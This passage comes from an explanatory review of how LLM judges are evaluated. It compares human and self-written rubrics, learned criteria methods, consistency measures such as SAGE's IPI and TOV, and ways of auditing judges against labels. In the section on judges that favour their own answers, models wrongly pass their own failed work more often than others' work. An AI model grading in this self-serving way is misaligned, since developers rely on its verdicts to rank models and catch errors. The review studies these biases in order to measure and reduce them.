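Retraining the judges on newer answers improved their accuracy on those answers in every case, by up to 7.6 points, usually with little loss of accuracy on older ones. For two of the three judge models, some further training on newer answers worked almost as well as starting again from scratch, so a full retrain may not be necessary.

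Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, even when the answers came from the same models. A score on familiar questions therefore overstates how well a trained judge will do in practice. Singh and colleagues used models such as Llama 3.3 70B to represent the newer generation, and today's models are much more advanced. A developer who trains a judge should expect to keep testing it on new questions and current answers, and to retrain it when its accuracy drops.

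## Whether a judge's own criteria are good enough

A fixed rubric helps only if it contains the right criteria and the judge applies them properly. People who let a judge write its rubric from the question alone expect a capable model to do both the choosing and the applying. Sun and colleagues think such a model fails to choose the right criteria, because models tend to list generic qualities such as clarity and completeness.

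### Wrong criteria and misapplied criteria

*RubricBench*, which introduced a benchmark of the same name in March 2026, contains a clear case of each failure.

In the first, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, while the other assumes 3% and calculates a total. The human rubric requires an answer to point out the missing rate, avoid calculating from a guess and ask the user. The model's own rubric only covers whether the arithmetic is right for whatever rate the answer assumed, so the answer that guesses scores higher. But the total depends heavily on the rate, since 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3% a year and to about 689,000 at 6%. Applying the model's rubric more carefully wouldn't help, because the answer that asks for the rate has no arithmetic to check.

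In the second case, a user wants to fix some code that places planets at random. The human rubric correctly requires a complete replacement for one function. Answer A contains the whole function, while answer B contains only a patch. The judge writes that B fails this requirement but still chooses B for its better diagnosis.

Giving the judge a human rubric helps show whether its errors come from poor criteria or from misapplying them. If accuracy rises, the judge's own criteria were causing errors. The remaining errors come from the judge misapplying the rubric or from mistakes in the human rubrics and labels.

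### The gap between human and self-written rubrics

The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. The researchers kept pairs likely to mislead a judge, such as those where the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one or sounded more confident. For each question, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six items.

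Seven judges averaged 50.4% accuracy with no rubric, 56.2% with rubrics they wrote themselves and 82.6% with human rubrics. Guessing would score 50%. Every judge did at least 22 percentage points better with human rubrics than with its own. The lowest score with human rubrics, GPT-4o mini's 73.4%, was higher than the best score with self-written rubrics, Gemini 3 Pro's 60.4%.

The annotators' rubrics separated the better answers from the worse ones, even though the annotators wrote them without seeing the answers. So most of the gap can't be due to writing rubrics without seeing the answers, which is the weakness CDRRM and OpenRS are meant to fix.

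More computation at test time didn't close the gap either. When GPT-4o mini used 32 self-written rubrics per question instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most one point. Adding human criteria, however, raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight. For both judges, two human criteria gave far higher accuracy than any of the self-written sets.

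The researchers also found that five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the items in the human rubrics. CheckEval, which recovered the most, starts from broad criteria chosen by people.

Between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched nothing in the human rubric. *RubricBench* calls this the hallucination rate, but it depends heavily on how many items a method writes. One method, OpenRubric, wrote an average of 15.4 items per question. Even if five of them had matched all five items in a human rubric, 68% would have had no match, close to the actual 73%. Some unmatched items may be reasonable criteria that the annotators left out. The more serious problem is that OpenRubric missed more than half of the human items.

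The gap was especially wide on safety questions, though there were only about 80. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 25–29% of the time with self-written rubrics and 89–91% with human ones. The human rubrics include rules about when to refuse, which models often leave out of their own.

### Learning better criteria

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same pairs with their own prompts. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between self-written and human rubrics was 24 points, close to the 28 in the original study. But they found little evidence that a self-written rubric is better than none. Across five judges, the average was 57.3% with self-written rubrics and 57.4% without, and the effect ranged from a gain of 7.9 points to a loss of 6.1.

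Self-written rubrics lowered scores on three benchmarks of more ordinary pairs. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own. Following the wrong criteria can lower a judge's score more when the judge already chooses well without them.

Their own method, Support Vector Rubrics (June 2026), learns a stock of criteria from about 36,600 labeled pairs:

1. **Collect criteria.** A model compares the preferred and rejected answers in each pair and proposes criteria that tell them apart.
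2. **Select and weight.** A small network learns which criteria suit which questions, and each criterion gets a weight for its importance.
3. **Refine.** The model writes further criteria for pairs that the system gets wrong or only just gets right, and for new answers with deliberate flaws. The system drops criteria that contribute little.
4. **Judge.** For a new question, the system selects six criteria before it sees any answer. The judge marks both answers on each one, and the weighted total decides the winner.

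With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as with human rubrics (83.1%). Four other judges using the criteria scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the success to criteria that distinguish between close answers rather than describe good ones. Their ablations suggest that the weights matter more. When the six selected criteria were weighted equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, only 5.3 points above self-written rubrics. Accuracy was 73.5% when the system learned the weights but the model proposed criteria by describing good answers.

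In the bread example, changing the weights can reverse the result. Answer B beat answer A by four passes to two under the earlier five-item rubric. If the item for the correct cause counted four times as much as any other item, A would win by 5 to 4 with the same criteria and marks.

The result may not hold on other data. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the system could still have learned the preferences of HelpSteer3's labelers. On the three ordinary benchmarks, the system averaged 87.2%, barely more than the same judge without a rubric.

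The learned and human criteria also led to different verdicts on 27% of pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. In one such pair, the user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction. Under the learned criteria, a list of suggestions beat the rewritten text because no criterion covered whether the answer had done the task.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method that needs no labeled preferences. GPT-5.1 reads example answers and writes five draft rubrics, and the system keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then fills gaps in that rubric, partly by having GPT-5.1 write bad answers that the rubric might still accept. It also removes criteria that favor the weak model or that an evasive answer could meet.

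Tkachenko and colleagues then scored eight new answers per task with both the generated rubric and an expert's. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.359 for a single draft and 0.393 for RRD, an earlier method that splits broad criteria into narrower ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.428 means that the two rubrics rank a pair of answers in the same order about 65% of the time. Without a matching figure for two experts who write rubrics independently, it is hard to tell how much better the generated rubrics could get.

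Rubricon's rubrics also worked better in training. A small model trained with them scored 4.5% higher on held-out medical questions, graded by physicians' criteria, than one trained with RRD's. However, GPT-5.1 both wrote the rubrics and served as the strong model, so the method could favor criteria that suit GPT-5.1's own tendencies.

| Source of the rubric | Accuracy, *RubricBench* | Accuracy, Sun and colleagues | Accuracy, Tkachenko and colleagues | Correlation with expert rubrics |
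|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 52.0% | 55.2% | – | – |
| The judge, from the question alone | 56.4% | 59.0% | – | – |
| A model, one draft with example answers | – | – | – | 0.359 |
| RRD | – | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.393 |
| Rubricon | – | – | 59.8% | 0.428 |
| Support Vector Rubrics | – | 82.8% | – | – |
| People | 84.7% | 83.1% | – | – |

Figures are comparable only within a column. The first two accuracy columns use GPT-OSS-120B on all 1,147 pairs, but with different prompts. The third uses GPT-5 mini as the judge and counts only pairs with clearly different rubric scores, so Rubricon's 59.8% isn't comparable with the 82.8% for Support Vector Rubrics. Its lead over RRD in that column is well within the margin of error.

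### Agreement with other models and with people

A judge may apply its own criteria consistently and still disagree with others. *Learning to Judge* tested this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o, wrote criteria for a whole task, such as summarising news articles, and then used them to score outputs.

On average, about three quarters of each model's distinct criteria matched one that people had used for the task. This overlap is much higher than in RubricBench, but the criteria here were broad, such as coherence and relevance. Models seem to identify the general dimensions of quality but often miss the specific requirement that determines the right judgment on a question.

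Each model scored the outputs twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. When the models used their own criteria, the two scores matched 69% of the time on average and had an average correlation of 0.71. With human criteria, the figures were 71% and 0.76. The models scored consistently under both kinds of criteria, and slightly more consistently under the human ones. These averages, calculated from the published results of *Learning to Judge*, don't support the paper's conclusion that models interpret their own criteria best.

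Agreement between models depended on the subject. When several models applied criteria that GPT-4o or Llama had written for casual dialogue, their reliability ranged from 0.40 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means the models are interchangeable. On biomedical summaries, it never exceeded 0.20.

The models' scores also correlated better with human scores for dialogue (about 0.8) than for biomedical summaries (−0.09 to 0.30). They used human criteria in this test, so poor self-written criteria can't have caused the low correlation on summaries. The models probably lacked the knowledge to judge whether a summary was accurate.

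### Adding machine metrics

A program can sometimes supply information the judge lacks. In *Co-Eval*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, the criteria planner, to write weighted criteria for a task. The system then matches each criterion with suitable measurements from a library of about 50 machine metrics. For Python code, these include a compiler and tools that look for likely bugs. The judge receives the results along with the code.

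With the criteria and metrics, Llama-3.1-70B's scores on a set of Python tasks had a correlation of 0.547 with human ratings. The headline gain of 0.324 is over scoring each program separately. Scoring several programs together had already raised the correlation to 0.453, so the criteria and metrics added only 0.094.

Criteria without metrics did little to reduce the judge's preference for length. Wu and colleagues made longer versions of answers and deliberately added errors to them. When the judge scored the versions together, it ranked the longer, faulty one first 98% of the time. Planned criteria lowered this to 88%, and adding metrics lowered it to 14%. When the judge scored the versions separately, the rate was only 22%, so the metrics mostly undid a problem that joint scoring had created. The result still shows that good criteria may not be enough, since a judge can't apply the criterion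 "the code must work" if it can't tell whether the code works.

### Judges that favor their own answers

One might expect self-preference to disappear when every criterion has an objective answer. In April, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that it doesn't. Twelve models marked their own and each other's work against formatting rules and software tests, and a program established the correct marks. The researchers then looked only at items that an answer had failed:

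ratio = (how often the judge wrongly passes its own answers) ÷ (how often it wrongly passes unrelated models' answers).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On formatting rules, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, though the effect was statistically significant for only two. On the software tests, GPT-OSS-120B's ratio was 6 and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 marked 97% of the test items correctly, so its high ratio reflects a small number of errors.

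Favoritism may not be the only cause. A model that misunderstands a programming problem when writing code could misunderstand it the same way when grading the code, and so pass its own mistake. In either case, a judge from a different model family is safer.

On formatting rules, the bias was much stronger in pairwise comparison than with rubrics, and about as strong when judges gave a single overall score. The test of different formats left out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money. A panel of five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

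Self-preference can also occur with rubrics that call for more judgment. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain. That difference could change the ranking of closely matched models.

### Applying a good rubric

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (January 2026), Hong, Yao and colleagues take a human rubric as given and try to make a judge apply it properly. In their method, RULERS, a model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the system uses that same checklist for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. A program checks this evidence where it can. The system then calibrates the marks to the scale that people use, based on 200 human-scored examples.

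The table shows GPT-4o mini's agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It penalizes large differences more than small ones.

| Texts | One overall score | One overall score, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
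| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

All three methods start from the same human rubric, so the differences come from how the judge applies it. Calibration alone produced between a third and just over half of the improvement. Some of the rest may come from better weights, because RULERS gives the calibration step a separate score for each trait, and that step can learn how much each trait should count. The calibrated baseline gives it only one number. Locking the checklist had a smaller effect, with kappa falling by 0.02 to 0.07 without locking.

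*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) held the rubric fixed and varied the judge. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between judges explained 0.2%. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same scores.

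Lin then removed the criteria and score levels from the rubric for twelve of the questions but kept the official answer. Reliability did not measurably change (0.880 before and 0.888 after). Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by about 7 points out of 100. The study is therefore better evidence for answer keys than for written criteria. A rubric the judge writes itself lacks an official answer, so when an official answer exists, a developer may gain more by adding it than by refining the criteria.

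No human graded these answers, so the study measures consistency rather than accuracy. This is a particular concern for the essays, because the judges scored all six writers' essays within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, however much guidance the judges had. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

Lin found no self-preference. Both model families scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher than Luna's, and Luna did so by a larger margin than Sonnet. Lin's results might differ from those of Pombal and colleagues because Lin's judges had the official answers, and a judge that has the correct answer depends less on its own solution. But Lin tested only two model families and compared average scores, which could hide a bias that appears only on failed items.

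### What would settle the dispute

RubricBench suggests that judges lose more accuracy from using wrong criteria than from misapplying criteria, at least on pairs chosen to mislead them. Researchers could test this directly by having people and LLM judges apply the same rubrics, written by the judges, to the same pairs. If people chose the right answers and the judges didn't, the judges would be misapplying criteria that were good enough. If people also chose wrongly, the criteria would be the problem.

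The experiment should also test criteria separately from weights. People could set the weights for a judge's rubric items without changing the items. If accuracy then came close to that of human rubrics, models would already be able to identify the right criteria and would only be failing to weight them correctly. A second, independently written human rubric for each question would show how much two good rubrics differ, and so how close a judge's rubric could reasonably come to a human one.

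The pairs should include ordinary ones as well as misleading ones, because self-written rubrics lowered accuracy on the ordinary pairs that Sun and colleagues tested. They should also come from a source that none of the methods used for training. If Support Vector Rubrics still matched human rubrics on such pairs, that would be strong evidence that a system can learn good criteria from preferences, without a person writing a rubric for each question.

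## Whether a more consistent judge is a more accurate one

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct labels, which are expensive and often disputed. SAGE needs no labels and costs a few dollars to run, and Feng and colleagues argue that its scores can substitute for measured accuracy. If they are right, a developer could choose a judge, or decide whether a self-written rubric helps, without labeling any answers.

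### Why contradictions imply errors

Suppose the answers to a question have a true ranking, possibly with ties. Correcting all of a judge's errors would make its verdicts fit that ranking. TOV is the smallest number of changes that makes the verdicts fit some ranking, so the judge must have made at least that many errors.

A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both presentation orders has a stable cycle, with a TOV of 2. If the true ranking is A, B, C, only the preference for C over A is wrong, so the judge makes two errors, one in each order. If the true ranking is C, B, A, the other two preferences are wrong, so the judge makes four errors. Whatever the true ranking is, the judge makes at least two errors.

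The argument holds only if a true ranking exists. This is a reasonable assumption for six programs that pass different numbers of tests, but a doubtful one for the two bread answers, because people can disagree about whether the explanation matters more than the tips.

The bound is also weaker than it looks, because a judge must have at least TOV correct verdicts as well as at least TOV errors. If there are no ties, a verdict is correct exactly when it disagrees with the reverse of the true ranking. The reverse is also a ranking, so at least TOV verdicts must disagree with it.

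A lower TOV widens the range of accuracy a judge could have, raising the maximum and lowering the minimum. On SAGE's hard set, Gemini-2.5-Pro had a TOV of 4.079 out of 30 verdicts, so its accuracy, ignoring ties, could be anywhere from 14% to 86%. Llama-3.1-8B had a TOV of 8.869, which gives a range of 30% to 70%.

### The correlation across judges

Logic alone can't show where in that range real judges fall, so Feng and colleagues compared the SAGE scores of their thirteen judges with the judges' error rates on two labeled benchmarks. The table gives Spearman correlations, which equal 1 if two measures rank the judges in the same order.

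| Error rate on | Correlation with IPI | Correlation with TOV |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 0.802 | 0.791 |
| RewardBench2 | 0.890 | 0.879 |

Thirteen judges give only a rough estimate, since a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.94. Even so, the correlation is good evidence that a developer choosing between existing models can expect the more consistent one to make fewer errors.

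The lower bound doesn't explain these correlations, because SAGE's own answers have no labels and the errors were measured on other answers. General ability is a more likely explanation. A capable model notices the same flaw whichever order the answers come in, and it also picks the right answer more often.

Results from Norman and colleagues suggest that the link between consistency and accuracy depends on the benchmark. They measured position bias on MT-Bench as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%, and agreement with labels by Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between low position bias and high κ is 0.61 on JudgeBench but only 0.15 on MT-Bench (calculated from their published scores). GPT-5.4 mini had one of the smallest position biases, 0.013, but the lowest κ on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench correlation may be weak partly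 because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the bias measure, and partly because the judges' κ values on MT-Bench are very similar.

Feng and colleagues also report that the width of the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated leaderboard, correlates with IPI (0.64) and TOV (0.60). But narrow intervals are another form of consistency. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) warns that benchmarks with LLM judges can produce high-confidence rankings that are largely noise.

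None of these correlations shows whether making a particular judge more consistent would also make it more accurate. More consistent judges may be more accurate for some other reason, in which case increasing a judge's consistency alone would not improve its accuracy.

### A wrong rubric applied consistently

A hypothetical judge compares two answers to each of ten questions about storing food. In each pair, experts prefer the answer with the correct explanation. In pairs 1–6, that answer also has more tips, and the judge picks it in either order. In pairs 7–10, the other answer has more tips, and the judge picks whichever answer comes first. The judge then gets one of two rubrics and follows it perfectly.

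| | No rubric | "More tips wins" | "Correct cause wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, pairs 1–6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct verdicts, pairs 7–10 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| IPI | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 100% |

Both rubrics remove every inconsistency. One raises accuracy by 20 points and the other lowers it by 20, and IPI can't tell them apart.

Without ties, a pair that flips gives one correct verdict out of two. Once a method makes the pair stable, both verdicts are right or both are wrong. If a method stabilises a share s of all pairs, settles a share q of those correctly and changes nothing else, then

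change in accuracy = s × (q − ½).

Accuracy rises only if the method leads the judge to choose the right answer on more than half of these pairs. In SAGE, self-written rubrics lowered IPI by 0.069, so on these assumptions they could have changed accuracy by at most about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. A larger change would have to come from pairs on which the judge was already consistent.

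### Repeatable judges that disagree with people

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small open-weight judges that run on a local computer. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters wrote 300 answers to 100 questions on facts, instructions, maths, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times with the same rubric.

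| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was the more repeatable judge, but its scores were further from the human scores. Disagreement among the nine annotators can't explain this, because their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, unusually high for ratings of open-ended answers.

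Repeatability also did not reveal large differences between subject areas. On maths, Llama's correlation with human judgments was 0.026 and Qwen's was 0.506. The two judges correlated more with each other (0.531) than either did with people, so a developer who used one to check the other would have overestimated how well they agreed with people.

Both judges and the model that wrote the answers are small and old. Tiwari also only reran identical prompts, which is the easiest consistency test to pass. The results show that repeatability is a poor predictor of accuracy, but not whether stability under order reversal is a better one.

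The same gap between consistency and accuracy appears in the larger set of judges that Norman and colleagues tested. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench, but it had the strongest position bias and the third-lowest κ on JudgeBench, 0.289. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at 0.977, but its κ was 0.841.

### Prompt consistency and agreement with people

Choi and colleagues measure these two properties separately with item response theory. In an exam, this statistical method estimates each student's ability and how well each question measures it. Here each answer takes the place of a student, with a hidden quality θ, and each version of the judge's prompt takes the place of an exam question. The chance that an answer scores at least k is

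P(score ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ))).

The parameter α describes how sharply the prompt separates good answers from bad ones, and βₖ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. The model estimates θ from the judge's scores, so θ is the answer's quality according to those scores.

The researchers tested seven judges with the original prompt and with versions that contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. A judge had to pass two tests on each criterion:

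- **Prompt consistency.** Answers with the same score should have a similar spread of θ under every version of the prompt. The spread may vary by at most 10%.
- **Reliability.** At least 70% of the variation in estimated quality should reflect differences between answers instead of estimation error.

No judge passed both tests on every criterion, and passing them didn't guarantee agreement with people. When judging whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, GPT-4o passed both tests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the second with a reliability of 0.55. But GPT-4o's quality estimates were farther from people's, at a distance of 0.55 compared with 0.26 for Gemini.

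That distance is a weak measure of accuracy, though, because it compares the overall distribution of estimates and would stay the same if they were shuffled among the summaries. Correlations between judges' and people's individual scores are more informative. They were 0.2 to 0.5 for text and close to zero for images, even though the image judges had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96. These judges ranked images reliably under a fixed prompt, but their rankings were almost unrelated to people's ratings. Choi and colleagues suggest that the judges and people may be evaluating different aspects of quality.

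Choi and colleagues also tried to reduce the prompt variation in Qwen3-235B's naturalness ratings. More detailed instructions cut it from 23% to 13%, and adding a request for step-by-step reasoning cut it to 6%. The model's reliability stayed at 0.87. They didn't compare the new ratings with human ones, so it isn't clear whether the steadier judge was also more accurate.

### Methods tested on both outcomes

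A direct test applies one method to one judge and measures both consistency and accuracy. A few experiments come close, and their results differ:

- **Both improved.** FairJudge's training did this, but it used labels, which could have improved accuracy directly.
- **Consistency improved and accuracy didn't.** The software company DataRobot, in DataRobot's *Judging judges*, describes a judge with special training to resist certain reasoning phrases. The training worked against those phrases but did not improve the judge's overall agreement with human labels.
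- **Consistency improved and accuracy fell.** In reWordBench, training on paraphrases had this effect on safety questions.

Whether greater consistency improves accuracy also depends on the material being judged. Order swapping with the tie rule makes a judge consistent by definition, but it raised accuracy in one of Soumik's tests and lowered it in another.

For self-written rubrics, the evidence comes from separate studies. Feng and colleagues report IPI and TOV for their rubric experiment but not accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' tests on ordinary pairs, GPT-OSS-120B, probably the same judge that Feng and colleagues used, lost 8.5 points of accuracy when it used its own rubrics. This is more than twice the 3.5-point loss that stabilising pairs could have caused in SAGE, so the rubrics probably also overturned correct verdicts that had been stable. The questions and prompts differed too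 much between the studies to be sure.

### When the labels are inconsistent too

Feng and colleagues could reply that human labels are no better a standard, since people were inconsistent on a third of SAGE's hard pairs. That reply is in tension with their own use of labeled benchmarks to validate SAGE, but it deserves an answer.

Random errors in the labels lower the measured accuracy of good judges without changing their ranking. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a judge that is right 90% of the time will match 74% of the labels, and one that is right 80% of the time will match 68%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but a larger test set can still detect it.

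Errors that labelers share are more serious. If most of them prefer long answers, a judge with the same preference will seem more accurate than it is, and more labels from the same people won't fix this. A reversal test can't detect such a bias either.

Sometimes disagreement isn't an error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that a rater may consider several ratings reasonable but have to choose one. In the bread example, a label that allows either A or B would describe expert opinion better than a forced choice.

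DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose checking whether the judge agrees with individual experts about as often as the experts agree with each other. The experts grade the answers without seeing the judge's scores. If two experts agree 70% of the time, it makes little sense to reject a judge for agreeing with each of them 70% of the time. The paper proposes this step but doesn't carry it out, and its case study, an AI coach for dental hygiene students, had no expert grades.

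Tasks with checkable answers avoid much of this problem. A program can test whether code works, and a maths answer is right or wrong regardless of the labeler's taste. Such tasks also reveal differences between judges that preference labels can hide. In Norman and colleagues' tests, κ ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, which uses preference labels, and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

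But correctness is only part of quality. A judge that reliably spots failing programs may still be poor at deciding which of two correct explanations is clearer, so a developer who needs it to judge clarity still needs human labels.

### Checking a judge against labels

Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges in October. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

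1. **Internal stability.** Score the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous.
2. **Agreement with experts.** Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
3. **Several judges.** Use separate judges for separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, and run at least two different models on the same output.

The second part is the only one that tests accuracy. The correction matters because raw agreement flatters a lenient judge when most items are good. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 models recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. On a test set where 90% of the feedback is valid, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would match 88.9% of the labels, slightly fewer than a judge that approved everything. Kappa exposes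 the problem:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is 85.1%, so κ is only about 0.25. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge in SAGE, was also the best of the 14 at catching invalid feedback, but it missed nearly half of it.

Raw agreement and κ are only comparable if they are calculated on the same items. Norman and colleagues found that κ was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge on MT-Bench, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But if chance agreement is about one third, as they assume, 85% raw agreement would give a κ of 0.775, not the roughly 0.48 they report. Their raw agreement figure excludes pairs that people called ties. If κ includes those pairs, the mismatch probably explains much of the gap.

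The third part of Google's guidance, consensus between models, needs the most caution. Lagonsin reports that it is meant to help teams spot a decline in quality without immediate human review. Comparing judges can reveal disagreements, but judges can also agree because they share a bias, so DeShong and colleagues use such comparisons only to screen judges before experts test them. In AICET's study, majority voting lowered the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected lowered it to 2.8%, because that rule corrects for the judges' shared leniency.

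Norman and colleagues also recommend showing every pair in both orders and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. An older developer guide, Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, recommends refining the judge's prompt until its verdicts match human labels, then testing it on new inputs. This test matters because a revised rubric can pass a benchmark check while shifting verdicts on other inputs.

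### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment should measure consistency and accuracy on the same pairs, for the same judge, before and after a change in rubric:

1. **Choose questions with trustworthy labels.** Half could be coding tasks with six programs each, ranked by how many hidden tests they pass. This gives a true ranking, including ties. The other half could be open questions on which several experts judge every pair independently and may accept either answer.
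2. **Vary only the rubric.** The judge uses a generic checklist as a baseline, then its own rubric, an expert's rubric and a plausible but wrong one, such as a rubric that rewards short code with many comments. All four have the same number of items and require the same form of reply.
3. **Check that the judge follows the rubric.** Feuer and colleagues measure how much of a judge's overall verdict its explicit criteria explain. If the judge ignores the wrong rubric, its results reveal nothing about the effect of wrong criteria.
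4. **Measure both outcomes.** Record IPI, TOV, tie rate and accuracy for each rubric, with repeated runs to estimate random variation.

The most informative pairs are those whose verdicts flip with the generic checklist but become stable with another rubric. The researchers should count how many of these pairs end up with the correct verdict. Because some verdicts will flip by chance, they should use one set of runs to identify the unstable pairs and another to score them. They should also count how many already stable verdicts each rubric changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

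Distinguishing a 60% success rate from 50% takes about 190 newly stable pairs. If a rubric stabilises 7% of pairs, as in SAGE, getting that many requires roughly 2,800 pairs in total, or about 190 questions with six answers each. Pairs from the same question share answers, so the number of questions needed would be higher, but SAGE's 650 might well be enough.

If the wrong rubric lowers IPI as much as the expert's does, a developer can't use IPI to tell whether a rubric is good. If the judge's own rubric settles clearly more than half of the unstable pairs correctly, without overturning many correct verdicts, then making that judge more consistent also made it more accurate. Running the experiment on a dozen judges would show whether the rubrics that reduce IPI most also raise accuracy most. Feng and colleagues' correlations don't show this, because they compare different judges instead of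 the same judge before and after a change.
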